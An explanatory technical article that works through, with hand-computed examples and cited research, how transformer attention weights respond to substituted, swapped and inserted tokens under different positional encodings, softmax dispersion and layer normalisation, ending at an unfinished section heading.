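# How Transformer Attention to Positions Responds to Changed Tokens in Long Sequences

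## How attention finds a position and what it means to change a token

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols) and computes a prediction from them. A transformer language model predicts the next token. Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of information from the others. The weights can depend on what those tokens are and on their positions in the sequence.

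A transformer has to take word order into account, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. If part of a model has learned to pick out the previous token, for example, it should do so whatever that token is, and ideally in sequences longer than any in its training data. Researchers test this by replacing or moving tokens and checking whether the attention weights or the model's answer change. Arithmetic simple enough to do by hand explains much of what they find.

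### One attention head, three tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and described attention as a lookup. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for it. An attention head, the unit that performs one lookup, multiplies the embedding by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the token receiving information with every token's key. The better a key matches the query, the more of that key's value the receiving token gets.

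Take the tokens "red green blue" and work out what the head delivers at "blue". Suppose the query there is (2, 1) and the keys of the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The score of each token, which many papers call its logit, is the dot product of query and key: multiply matching entries and add. That gives 2 for "red", 1 for "green" and 0 for "blue" itself. (Vaswani and colleagues also divide by the square root of the key's length, which the example leaves out.)

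Softmax then turns scores into attention weights that sum to one:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30 (real values are vectors), the head's output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, because it cancels in the fraction. "Red" gets the most weight because its score is 1 higher than the next highest, a gap called the margin. No weight reaches zero while the scores are finite, so every extra token slightly reduces the weight on the others. Over long sequences this leads to dispersion, the spreading of attention weight over more and more tokens.

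Language models add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the head sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so "green" can draw on the earlier "red" but not on the later "blue". Changing a token can therefore affect only its own position and later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last position, which can draw on every token in the sequence.

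Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and the model stacks these layers. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads and stacks of 6 layers; Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has 16 heads per layer. After the heads, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the model adds each step's output to its input. From the second layer on, the vector at a position is a mixture of that token and earlier ones, so a replaced token also has a diluted effect on the keys and values of the tokens after it.

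Under a causal mask, stacking attention layers favors early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces every route by which one token can influence another through the layers. Early tokens have more routes, and as layers are added, the first token's share of influence approaches one, whatever the text. The paper's equations leave out the feed-forward networks and the step that adds each layer's input back in, so the result points to a tendency in real models and is far from a full description of them.

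### How position enters the score

The dot product above does not depend on where a token is in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues originally addressed this with absolute position encodings, adding to each embedding a vector that depends only on position and is made of sine and cosine waves of many lengths. Learned position vectors worked about as well in their tests, though a learned table has no entries for positions past its end. If e is the token embedding and p is the position vector, the first-layer score compares (e + p) at the query with (e + p) at the key, which expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Replacing the token at the key changes only the two terms that contain its embedding. A first-layer head can therefore attend by position without being affected by the replacement only to the extent that its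 matrices suppress those two terms.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotary position encoding (RoPE), which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes as the predominant method. RoPE adds nothing to the embedding. The head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product as it was, the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and on their content. In the standard version the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian, according to Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*

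Barbero and colleagues also showed how a head can use RoPE to find the previous token. In their construction, every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated back by one step. For the fastest pair of dimensions, which turns one radian per token, the score of a token r places back is proportional to cos(r − 1). The previous token gets the full score, while the current token and the one two places back each get 0.54 of it. Larger queries and keys can widen this margin without limit. In a long text, the head also needs pairs that rotate at other speeds, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns and a token 45 places back therefore gets 0.9998 of the top score from the fastest pair. In Gemma 7B's first layer, Barbero and colleagues found one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current one, and both rely on the fast pairs. The construction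 assumes identical keys, so a substituted token with an unusual key still changes the score at its own position, even though RoPE supplies the distances.

The last option is no positional encoding, or NoPE. The score is then the plain dot product, so two copies of a word get the same score from a given query wherever they stand. Barbero and colleagues used this to prove that a NoPE head cannot form the previous-token pattern. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without a causal mask, such a network ignores the order of the other tokens. With the mask, it can recover position. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) constructed a head whose keys are all equal. At the t-th token, this head spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, so a special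 start token gets weight 1/t, and the feed-forward network can work out t from that. Only replacing the start token can disturb this count. The signal gets fainter as t grows, however, because the weight drops by 0.009 between the 10th and 11th tokens but by only a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that this, or something like it, also happens in trained models. Their 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE language model predicted text almost as well as one with learned position vectors, and a small classifier could predict token positions from its middle layers, though less precisely for later tokens. When they shuffled the tokens before a given one, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. Models with neither positional encodings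 nor a causal mask failed badly. Wu and colleagues doubt that the mask imitates a positional encoding, and instead attribute the model's sensitivity to token order to the growing influence of early tokens.

Layer normalisation complicates this. At set points in each layer, the model subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every vector a standard size before learned scaling factors are applied. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, if the model adds a position vector to an embedding and then normalises the sum, replacing the token changes the size of the position's part even though the position is the same. Implementations also add a small constant, epsilon, to the variance in the divisor. Without it, the vectors (3, −3) and (0.003, −0.003) would both become (1, −1), so a tiny difference could become a large one.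 With an epsilon of 0.00001, the smaller vector becomes roughly (0.69, −0.69), and the division can enlarge a vector at most about 316-fold. Theorems on how far a changed token can move the output often depend on whether epsilon is zero.

### Looking up by place and looking up by content

In the sentence "Ann chose red, Bob chose blue, Cid chose green", "blue" answers both "What is the second colour?" and "What colour did Bob choose?" The first question calls for position-based retrieval, which finds an item by its place in a sequence. The second calls for content-based retrieval, which finds an item by matching its content. Editing the sentence can change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other.

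| Change to the sentence | The second colour | Bob's colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | blue | blue |
| Replace "Ann" with "Eve" | blue | blue |
| Replace "Bob" with "Eve" | blue | no answer |
| Replace "blue" with "pink" | pink | pink |
| Swap the names "Ann" and "Bob" | blue | red |
| Swap the first two clauses | red | blue |
| Add "Eve chose pink" at the front | red | blue |

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, apply the distinction to individual heads. A positional head's scores depend on a token's position and not its identity, while a symbolic head is the reverse. They tested their measures on prompts similar to the sentence above, with 256 names and favourite colours followed by a question about one person.

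A model can be good at finding tokens by content but poor at finding them by position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *The Position Curse* that language models that almost always find a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens still have trouble retrieving the last few items of a short list. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained the same small architecture on two tasks, jumping back a given number of places and jumping to a matching letter. Performance held up much better on longer inputs in the letter task.

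### Substitutions, swaps and added tokens

Experimenters change sequences in three main ways. A substitution replaces one token with another at the same position. A swap exchanges the tokens, or blocks of tokens, at two positions. An insertion adds tokens, which lengthens the sequence and can shift the tokens after it to later positions.

The usual measure of difference between two sequences of equal length is relative Hamming distance, the fraction of positions at which they differ. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) build their main theorem on it in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. One substitution is a distance of 0.1 in a sequence of 10 tokens and 0.001 in a sequence of 1,000, so changing one token counts for less in a longer text. Swapping two different tokens counts as two changes. The measure ignores which positions changed and what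 the new tokens mean, so a typo in a greeting and a missing "not" in a contract can be equally far from the original.

This measure doesn't work for added tokens, whose effect depends on the encoding. Adding a token at the front gives every later token a new position vector under absolute encoding, but leaves the distances among the old tokens unchanged under RoPE. Under either encoding, inserting a token between the query and its target moves them one position further apart.

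Which token changes also matters. In the earlier example, "red green blue", the head at "blue" attends mostly to "red", which we will assume is the correct target.

Replacing "red" with a token that has the same key but a value of 50 leaves the attention weights unchanged and raises the output from 14.2 to about 41. This is what position-based retrieval requires, since the head reads from the same position and returns the new content. If the new token also had a different key, the head might no longer find that position.

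If we instead keep "red" and replace "green" with a token whose key is (1, 1), the new token's score is 3, and the weight on "red" falls from 0.67 to 0.26. The score of "red" is unchanged, but softmax normalizes the weights to sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights on all the others.

A change to the query is more drastic because it can change all the scores at once. If a new third token had the query (0, 2) and the old key, "green" would have the largest weight, 0.79. This is why Pasten and colleagues compare only sequences that end in the same token. Without that condition, a single substitution could completely change the prediction at any sequence length. Such a change would be reasonable, since the last token is usually the best clue to the next one.

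In a deep network these roles blur, because a bystander in one layer may have fed information to the target in the layer below.

### Two opposite failures

A model can miss a one-token change that alters the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues asked several models whether a correct Python function had a syntax error, then introduced one by replacing a single token, such as "=" with "for". In most cases, the models' answer stayed the same.

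A model can also react to a change that should not matter. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that shuffling the worked examples in a prompt can make a model perform much worse, even though the examples are independent and their order carries no information.

The obvious fix for either failure tends to cause the other. Making a model less sensitive to its input helps with shuffled examples but hurts with syntax errors. Calling a model or a head "robust" to changed tokens therefore means little without specifying the task. In the table above, giving the same answer after the first two clauses are swapped is right for Bob's colour but wrong for the second colour. If the task is to say whether a string contains an even number of 1s, replacing any 0 with a 1 should change the answer.

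A claim that a head attends to a particular position should also state the sequence length up to which it holds. Barbero and colleagues count a head as having learned the previous-token pattern if, for any small ε, it can put at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the previous token at every position up to a fixed maximum N. This definition does not cover positions beyond N.

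## One attention head with one token changed

A first-layer head at the last position of an n-token sequence computes its query from the last token. Replacing one earlier token, at position k, therefore leaves the query unchanged, along with the keys and values at all other positions. Only the score and value at position k change, so the effect on the head's output is simple enough to write exactly.

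### The effect of a substitution

Let e be the exponential of the old token's score and v its value, and let e′ and v′ be the same quantities for the new token. The normaliser Z is the sum of the exponentials of all n scores. The old output o is the sum of every exponential times its value, divided by Z, so before the division that sum is Z·o. The substitution removes e·v from it and adds e′·v′, and the normaliser becomes Z′ = Z − e + e′. The output therefore moves by

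(Z·o − e·v + e′·v′)/Z′ − o = [e′(v′ − o) − e(v − o)]/Z′

In the "red green blue" example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, the values were 10, 20 and 30, and the output was 14.2. Replacing "green" with a token that has a score of 3 and the same value, 20, raises the exponential at that position from 2.72 to 20.09 and the normaliser from 11.11 to 28.47. The output therefore rises by (20.09 − 2.72) × 5.75 / 28.47, or about 3.5, where 5.75 is the difference between 20 and the original output before rounding. The output changes even though the value doesn't, because the head now gives that value more weight.

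If the new token has the same score as the old one, the formula reduces to w(v′ − v), where w is the weight on position k. The formula also covers insertions (e = 0) and deletions (e′ = 0), as long as the shift in positions does not change the other scores.

A second way of writing the same quantity is easier to interpret. Let r be the output that the other tokens would produce without position k, and let w and w′ be the weights on position k before and after the substitution. Then the change is w′(v′ − r) − w(v − r). If w and w′ are both small, the output barely changes unless v or v′ is very far from r.

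How little is "little"? Suppose every score lies between −B and B, and no value vector is longer than V. Then e and e′ are at most exp(B), and Z′ is at least n·exp(−B). The old output is an average of values, so v − o and v′ − o have length at most 2V. Putting these into the formula gives

size of the change ≤ 4V·exp(2B)/n

With B and V fixed, one substitution matters less as the sequence grows. But no substitution can move an average of such vectors by more than 2V anyway, so the bound is informative only when n is greater than 2·exp(2B), which can be enormous.

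Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and recorded each head's spread, the gap between its highest and lowest score, which takes the place of 2B. The spread averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B, which makes the 1/n bound informative from about 600 tokens. The largest spread in that model, 14.78, requires more than 5 million tokens, and the largest in Gemma 7B, 32.74, requires hundreds of trillions. At the length of this file, the bound is therefore informative for a typical head but not for the sharpest ones.

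Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, proved a similar bound for prompts made of worked examples. Replacing one example moves the output by at most a constant divided by the prompt's length. The constant grows exponentially with the permitted size of the scores and with the number of layers. They also found two cases where the bound can fail, and the one-layer formula shows why. If the scores may grow with the logarithm of n, then exp(2B) can grow as fast as n and cancel the division by n. If the changed token is the last one, the query changes too.

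*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) has a related lemma that covers any change to the scores. It states that the total change in the attention weights is at most exp(δ)/n times the total change in the scores, where δ is the spread. The constant is slightly too small. With ten equal scores, a tiny increase in one of them changes the weights by a total of 0.18 per unit of score, but the lemma allows only about 0.10. Doubling the constant fixes this and keeps the 1/n factor.

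The 1/n result applies to changes at one position. In *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025) studied small random noise added to every score at once. They argue that the token-with-position terms act roughly like this noise when a model adds position vectors to embeddings. In their simulations with 100 to 10,000 tokens, the resulting disturbance to the weights did not necessarily shrink with length, because in a longer sequence each error has less effect but there are more of them.

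### What happens without the normaliser

Without the division by Z, the head's output would be the sum of exponentials times values, and substituting one token would change it by e′v′ − ev. This change can be as large as 2V·exp(B) at any sequence length n. The 1/n factor therefore comes entirely from dividing by Z, which grows with the sequence.

Veličković and colleagues point out that unnormalised forms of attention, such as linear and sigmoid attention, avoid dispersion for this reason, though they make it harder to rank items. But the undivided sum can grow in proportion to n. If a later step rescales the vector to a standard size, as layer normalisation does, one token's share of it may still be around 1/n.

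### The effect of a swap

Now exchange the tokens at positions j and k and leave the last token alone. Assume that each value depends only on its token.

In a purely positional head, the scores stay with the positions while the values travel with the tokens. The two positions used to contribute wⱼvⱼ + wₖvₖ and now contribute wⱼvₖ + wₖvⱼ, so the output changes by

(wⱼ − wₖ)(vₖ − vⱼ)

In a purely symbolic head, each token keeps its score when it moves. Swapping two tokens therefore only reorders the terms of the sum, and the output stays the same at any sequence length. For example, suppose the first two words of "red green blue" have scores of 2 and 1. Swapping "red" and "green" leaves the output at 14.2 if the scores belong to the words, but raises it to 18.5 if they belong to the positions.

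In this test, a changed output rules out a purely symbolic head, but an unchanged output doesn't confirm one. A positional head also leaves the output unchanged if it gives both positions the same weight or if the two tokens have the same value. In a long sequence, a positional head may give every position a tiny weight, so the swap barely changes the output and the head looks symbolic. Comparing the scores before softmax avoids this problem.

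With RoPE, a score depends on both content and distance, so many heads are neither purely content-based nor purely positional. For these heads, swapping two tokens counts as two substitutions, so the change is at most 8V·exp(2B)/n.

### The dispersion lemma

The bounds above already contain the fact that Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. Their lemma says that if all n scores lie between two fixed numbers m and M, and δ = M − m is the spread, then every attention weight satisfies

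exp(−δ)/n ≤ weight ≤ exp(δ)/n

Both limits follow from the definition of a weight as one exponential divided by a sum of n exponentials. The numerator is at most exp(M) and the sum is at least n·exp(m), which gives the upper limit. The numerator is also at least exp(m) and the sum at most n·exp(M), which gives the lower limit. As n grows with m and M fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including the weight on the token the head is supposed to find.

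The lemma requires bounded scores, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that scores are bounded throughout a transformer. A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, feed-forward networks are continuous, and attention takes averages, so the vectors at every layer stay inside a region that does not grow with the sequence. Queries, keys and scores are therefore bounded too. The argument also holds for sine and cosine position vectors, because their size is the same at every position, and for RoPE, because rotating a vector does not change its length. It does not hold for ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token of distance, so scores can fall without limit and the nearest tokens can keep most of the weight.

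To see dispersion in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to report the label of the item with the highest priority. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, compared with 10% for guessing. Pictures of the head's attention weights show them becoming less concentrated as the sets grow.

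Dispersion probably explains only part of that collapse. The priorities come from the same range regardless of the number of items, so the top two get closer together as the set grows. The expected gap between them is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this smaller gap from the effect of having more items.

Veličković and colleagues also apply the lemma to a one-token substitution. They take a sequence of n copies of one token and replace the first copy with a token that should change the answer. Once n exceeds exp(δ)/ε, where ε is the relative precision of the computer's arithmetic, the weight on the new token is below ε and a one-head classifier gives both sequences the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. For a head with Gemma 2B's average spread, computing entirely in 16-bit bfloat16, this would happen by about 38,000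 tokens. Deeper models that add each layer's input back to its output keep a separate copy of the token's information, but later heads still have to collect it.

At a much larger scale, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes language models' failure to find documents in a growing collection to the same cause, softmax dispersion.

### Limits on what one head can separate

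*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 1/n scaling is not specific to the exponential. Suppose exp is replaced with any smooth positive function F that does not depend on the sequence length, and each F(score) is divided by the sum of them all. If the scores are bounded, each weight still lies between C₁/n and C₂/n for two constants C₁ and C₂. The proof is the one above with F in place of exp. For softmax, the paper gives the limits as exp(±2Δ/T)/n, where Δ is the length of the query times the length of the key, and T is the temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax. Longer queries and keys or a lower temperature can widen the limits, but both limits remain proportional to 1/n.

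In the rest of the paper, they study how well a head separates the N tokens with the largest weights from the others. They add up the weighted embeddings of the top N into one vector, then sum its distances to the weighted embeddings of all the unselected tokens. They prove upper limits on this total and report that it "collapses" as N approaches the full length of the sequence. This is true for the trivial reason that the sum runs over unselected tokens, and none remain when N reaches the full length. They also confirm in GPT-2, with N fixed at 5, that the total grows roughly linearly with sequence length, as one would expect from a sum with more and more terms.

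Using *War and Peace* as input to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, they compared the distances in all 144 heads with those expected for a randomly chosen set of N tokens. A statistical test no longer detected a difference once N reached about 6% of the sequence, or some 60 of 1,024 tokens. They conclude that a head can single out only a small fraction of its context. The test is indirect, since failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

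In a second experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues counted a selected token as distinguishable if its weighted embedding was closer to the combined vector than any unselected token's was. The share of distinguishable tokens fell until N was about 16, then levelled off at 70 to 85%. They describe 80% as a hard limit on what a head can represent. It is better read as a finding about GPT-2, because the limits in their theorem depend on the weights and a chosen radius, and don't give that number. They also calculate that three heads working independently would together cover about 99% of the selected tokens.

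The paper's last result is that lowering the temperature T makes a head more selective but also more sensitive to small changes in the scores. When the two highest scores are nearly tied, a small change ε can reverse their order, and the weights then move by an amount proportional to ε/T. In GPT-2, the measured sensitivity followed 1/T for temperatures below 0.1 and was about a hundred times lower at temperatures of 1 and above. The paper gives an upper bound of 1/(4T) for this sensitivity, but two equal scores already reach 1/(2T). The bound should therefore be 1/(2T), though this correction doesn't change the trade-off between selectivity and sensitivity.

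### The margin a target needs

The dispersion lemma says that weights shrink but not whether a particular head is in trouble at a particular length. For that, consider a target whose score is higher than all the others by a margin γ, and let the other n − 1 tokens tie. The target's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−γ))

With a margin of 5, the target gets 148 times as much weight as any single bystander. Its share of the total weight is 0.60 in a sequence of 100 tokens but 0.015 in a sequence of 10,000.

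| Tokens in the sequence | Target's weight with a margin of 5 | The same after one bystander ties with the target | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

Solving the formula for γ gives the last column, γ = ln(9(n − 1)). Each tenfold increase in length raises the required margin by 2.3. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that the margin has to grow with the logarithm of the length to guarantee the target a fixed share of attention against the worst possible competitors.

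Logarithmic growth is slow, but a trained model's matrices are fixed, and so is the largest margin they can produce. Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.69 would hold 0.9 of the weight on one token against only about 33 tied bystanders. Its largest spread, 14.78, would do so against about 290,000. This is a rough comparison, because a head's margin can be much smaller than its spread, but it suggests that a few very sharp heads could manage long sequences while the average head could not. (Some proposed remedies multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length.)

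In real sequences, the other tokens' scores are not all equal, and most may be far below the target's. Another lemma in Bansal and colleagues' paper allows for this by counting only the m competitors whose scores are within Δ of the target's. The target's weight is then at most 1/(1 + m·exp(−Δ)). If a thousand tokens score within 5 of the target, its weight is at most 0.13, regardless of what the rest of the sequence contains. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), the effect of m padding tokens on a model's output also scales with m·exp(−Δ), so even a lot of padding is harmless if the gap Δ is large enough.

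In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) draw the competitors' scores independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest score tends to rise with the number of draws. They prove that the target's score must grow at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of effective distractors, or accuracy falls towards chance.

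This square root grows more slowly than the logarithm above, but over long sequences the target must not only beat the strongest distractor but also outweigh all of them together, which takes a higher score. Ghaffari and colleagues derive the square root from the strongest distractor alone, and they note that the sum of the others can also overwhelm the target. With σ = 1 and 10,000 distractors, their leading term gives a required score of about 4.3. A target with that score would get only around 0.004 of the weight, because the weights of thousands of ordinary tokens add up. To hold 0.9 of the weight, it would need a score of about 11.9.

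### When a rival appears

If a head gives its target token an attention weight of 0.9, and a new token with the same score as the target replaces one of the other tokens, the target and the new token each get about 0.47. If the new token's score is 2 higher than the target's, the target's weight falls to 0.12.

The same change to the dispersed head in the table, with a margin of 5 and 10,000 tokens, lowers the target's weight from 0.0146 to 0.0144. To take half the attention, a rival would have to outscore the target by 4.2, compared with 0.1 in the sharp head. The dispersed head is hard to capture mainly because its attention is so unfocused to begin with. Replacing the target itself with a token that has the same score moves the output by only 0.0146 of the difference between the old and new values. Within one layer, then, a single rival can draw a sharp head's attention away from its target,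 while a dispersed head gives its target little attention even before a token changes.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) prove in *The First Drop of Ink* that the target's attention weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the fraction of hard distractors rises. Hard distractors are relevant to the question but don't contain the answer, and the rest are easy. Suppose the target scores 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1, with 100 distractors. Making 10 of them hard cuts the target's weight from 0.97 to 0.21. Making the other 90 hard as well lowers it by only another 0.19. The weight flattens out because, once a few hard distractors dominate the normaliser, each additional one changes it by a smaller proportion.

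Something similar happens in trained models. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer prompts for five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In each model, Liu tracked the eight heads that attended to this sentence most when nothing surrounded it. When sentences of the same form filled the rest of the prompt, these heads' average attention to the hidden sentence fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31 across the five models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prediction stayed nearly as good until that attention fell to about 0.35, and then got worse quickly. In 2,048-token prompts, adding one sentence that gave a different code for the river reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about four on average. A second and third such sentence each had a smaller effect than the one before.

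Neutral filler barely hurt this model's performance, even at 32,000 tokens. That is consistent with the arithmetic if its retrieval heads are sharp, because keeping 0.35 of the weight on one token among 32,000 other tokens with equal scores takes a score margin of about 9.8, which is high for Gemma 2B but within its range. Liu did not intervene on the attention weights, so the results show that attention predicts the failures but not how far it causes them.

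Can a head be sharp and still safe from rivals? It can if changing a token cannot change its scores very much. With absolute position vectors and no layer normalisation, the score that a fixed query gives to a token in the first layer is a position term plus a content term. Suppose the position term favours the target's position by a margin μ, and the content term always lies between −C and C. In the worst case the target gets −C and every bystander gets C, which leaves a margin of μ − 2C. The head therefore keeps at least 0.9 on the right position, whatever the tokens are, if

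μ ≥ ln(9(n − 1)) + 2C

For 10,000 tokens and C = 1, the required positional margin is 13.4. A purely positional head has C = 0 and needs a margin of 11.4, and substituting an earlier token cannot change its weights. A purely symbolic head has no position term, so a second copy of the target's token always receives the same weight as the target. Layer normalisation complicates the condition because it scales the position vector by an amount that depends on the token.

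## Score signs and layer normalisation in GPT-2's first layer

The effect of this scaling on attention depends on the sign of the score. Usually the sign doesn't matter, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −7 and −8 give the same attention weights as 2, 1 and 0. The sign does matter if the model divides each token's score by a different number, or if one of the competing scores is always zero.

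### Constants that cancel

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to simplify GPT-2's first attention layer. GPT-2 adds a learned vector, the key bias, to every key. A given query's dot product with this bias is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the paper calls the key bias "completely meaningless". GPT-2 also has a query bias, which does not cancel because its dot product with a key depends on the key.

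The key bias does matter in models with RoPE. They rotate it along with the rest of the key, so it adds a different amount to the score at each distance.

### When each token has its own scale

Before GPT-2 computes queries and keys, layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which we call the token's scale. For a given query, a token's score is therefore a raw score divided by the token's scale, ignoring the constant that cancels.

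Each score is the raw score divided by the token's scale, so a larger scale moves the score towards zero, which raises a negative score and lowers a positive one. Suppose two tokens have scales of 1 and 3. If both raw scores are −6, the scores are −6 and −2, and the second token gets exp(4), or about 55, times as much weight as the first. If both raw scores are +6, the scores are 6 and 2, and the second token gets about 1/55 of the first one's weight.

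A substitution can therefore change the attention to a position by changing only the scale. If 100 tokens all have a raw score of −6 and a scale of 1, each gets a weight of 0.01. Replacing one of them with a token that has the same raw score but a scale of 3 raises the weight at that position to 0.36. If all the raw scores are +6, the same substitution lowers the weight to 0.0002.

Adding 12 to every raw score before the division turns the first case into the second, but adding it after the division changes nothing. Zero has a fixed meaning before the division because it is the raw score of a vector of zeros.

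GPT-2's scales usually differ much less than 1 and 3, which were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites earlier observations that the standard deviation varies little, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. But even if a substitution increases the scale by only 15%, a score of −5 becomes −4.35, and the token's weight nearly doubles relative to any other token's.

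The division also helps by ensuring that any token can get the highest score. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, point out that no query can give a token the highest score if its vector lies inside the region spanned by the other tokens' vectors. Scaling all the vectors to the same length prevents this. In a small language model with 8-dimensional vectors, at least 32% of the vectors in every layer could never get the highest score without scaling, compared with none with scaling. Brody and colleagues found that such effects are less evident in larger models.

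### A competitor with a score of zero

Some variants of softmax add 1 to the denominator:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Since exp(0) = 1, this is the same as adding an empty token whose score and value are both zero. The weights on the real tokens now sum to less than one, and how much less depends on the sign of their scores.

If 100 tokens all score −5, their exponentials add up to 0.67, so their total weight is 0.67/1.67, or 0.40. With 10,000 such tokens, the total weight is 0.985. If the scores are +5 instead, 100 tokens are enough to bring it above 0.999. A head with negative scores therefore gives these tokens little total weight in a short text and more as the text grows.

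This also changes the effect of a substitution. In the 100-token example, replacing one token with a token that scores 0 raises the weight at that position from 0.004 to 0.37 and the total weight on real tokens from 0.40 to 0.63. Under ordinary softmax, the new token would get a weight of 0.60, and the total would stay at 1. With 10,000 tokens, the two formulas give almost the same weights.

GPT-2 uses ordinary softmax, so none of this directly explains its behaviour. However, a real token whose score barely changes between texts, such as an attention sink, can have a similar effect. The other tokens' scores then matter relative to that token's score rather than to zero.

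### Separating position from token

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Kamoda and colleagues split each first-layer score into six terms, four from the combinations of embeddings and position vectors and two from the query bias. To measure how much a term matters, they subtracted it from the scores and calculated how much the attention weights changed. The table gives their results for heads 1 and 7, two of the layer's 12 heads.

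| Part of the query | Combined with the earlier token's embedding | Combined with the earlier token's position vector |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the current token | larger effect | smaller effect |
| Position vector of the current token | smaller effect | larger effect |
| Query bias | larger effect | larger effect |

For a fixed query, let T be the sum of the raw terms in the middle column and P the sum of those in the last column. The earlier token's score is (P + T)/σ, where σ is that token's scale.

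If every token had the same scale, the exponential of the score would be a position factor times a token factor. Replacing one token with another would then multiply the exponential at its position by the same ratio, wherever that position was. For example, if a position has half of the weight and the new token's factor is half the old one's, the position's weight falls to one third. Swapping two earlier tokens would also leave the sum of their scores unchanged, because the sum would still contain the same position and token terms.

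In GPT-2, the scale depends on the token, so this factoring is only approximate. A substitution that changes T to T′ and σ to σ′ changes the score by

P(1/σ′ − 1/σ) + T′/σ′ − T/σ

The first part of this formula is the change in the position term. To find how large this change could be, Kamoda and colleagues calculated one position term, the product of the two position vectors, using the mean, largest and smallest scales that tokens in the vocabulary produce. In head 1, the term runs from about −40 to 0, or −5 to 0 after GPT-2 divides it by 8. Because the term is negative, a token with a larger scale raises it.

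Rare tokens tend to have larger scales. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding. Replacing a common word with a rare one should therefore tend to raise this position term in head 1. But rarity also affects the token term. In head 7, the product of the query bias and the embedding has a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency, so rare tokens tend to score higher there too. To isolate the effect of scale, an experimenter would need substitutes about as common as the originals.

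Kamoda and colleagues also compared the position terms with GPT-2's actual attention on web text. In head 7, the position terms alone predicted the pattern well, with most of the attention at position 500 going to the nearest tokens. They did not predict head 1's attention, because that head gives very high scores to copies of the current token. Its token-with-token term ranges from about −50 to 100 and can easily outweigh the position terms.

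The split between P and T is also partly a convention. Adding the same vector to every position vector and subtracting it from every token embedding would leave GPT-2's output unchanged, but could change the sign of P or T, though not of their sum, P + T. After the first layer, each vector mixes information from several tokens, so this exact split is no longer possible.

### A negative score at the first position

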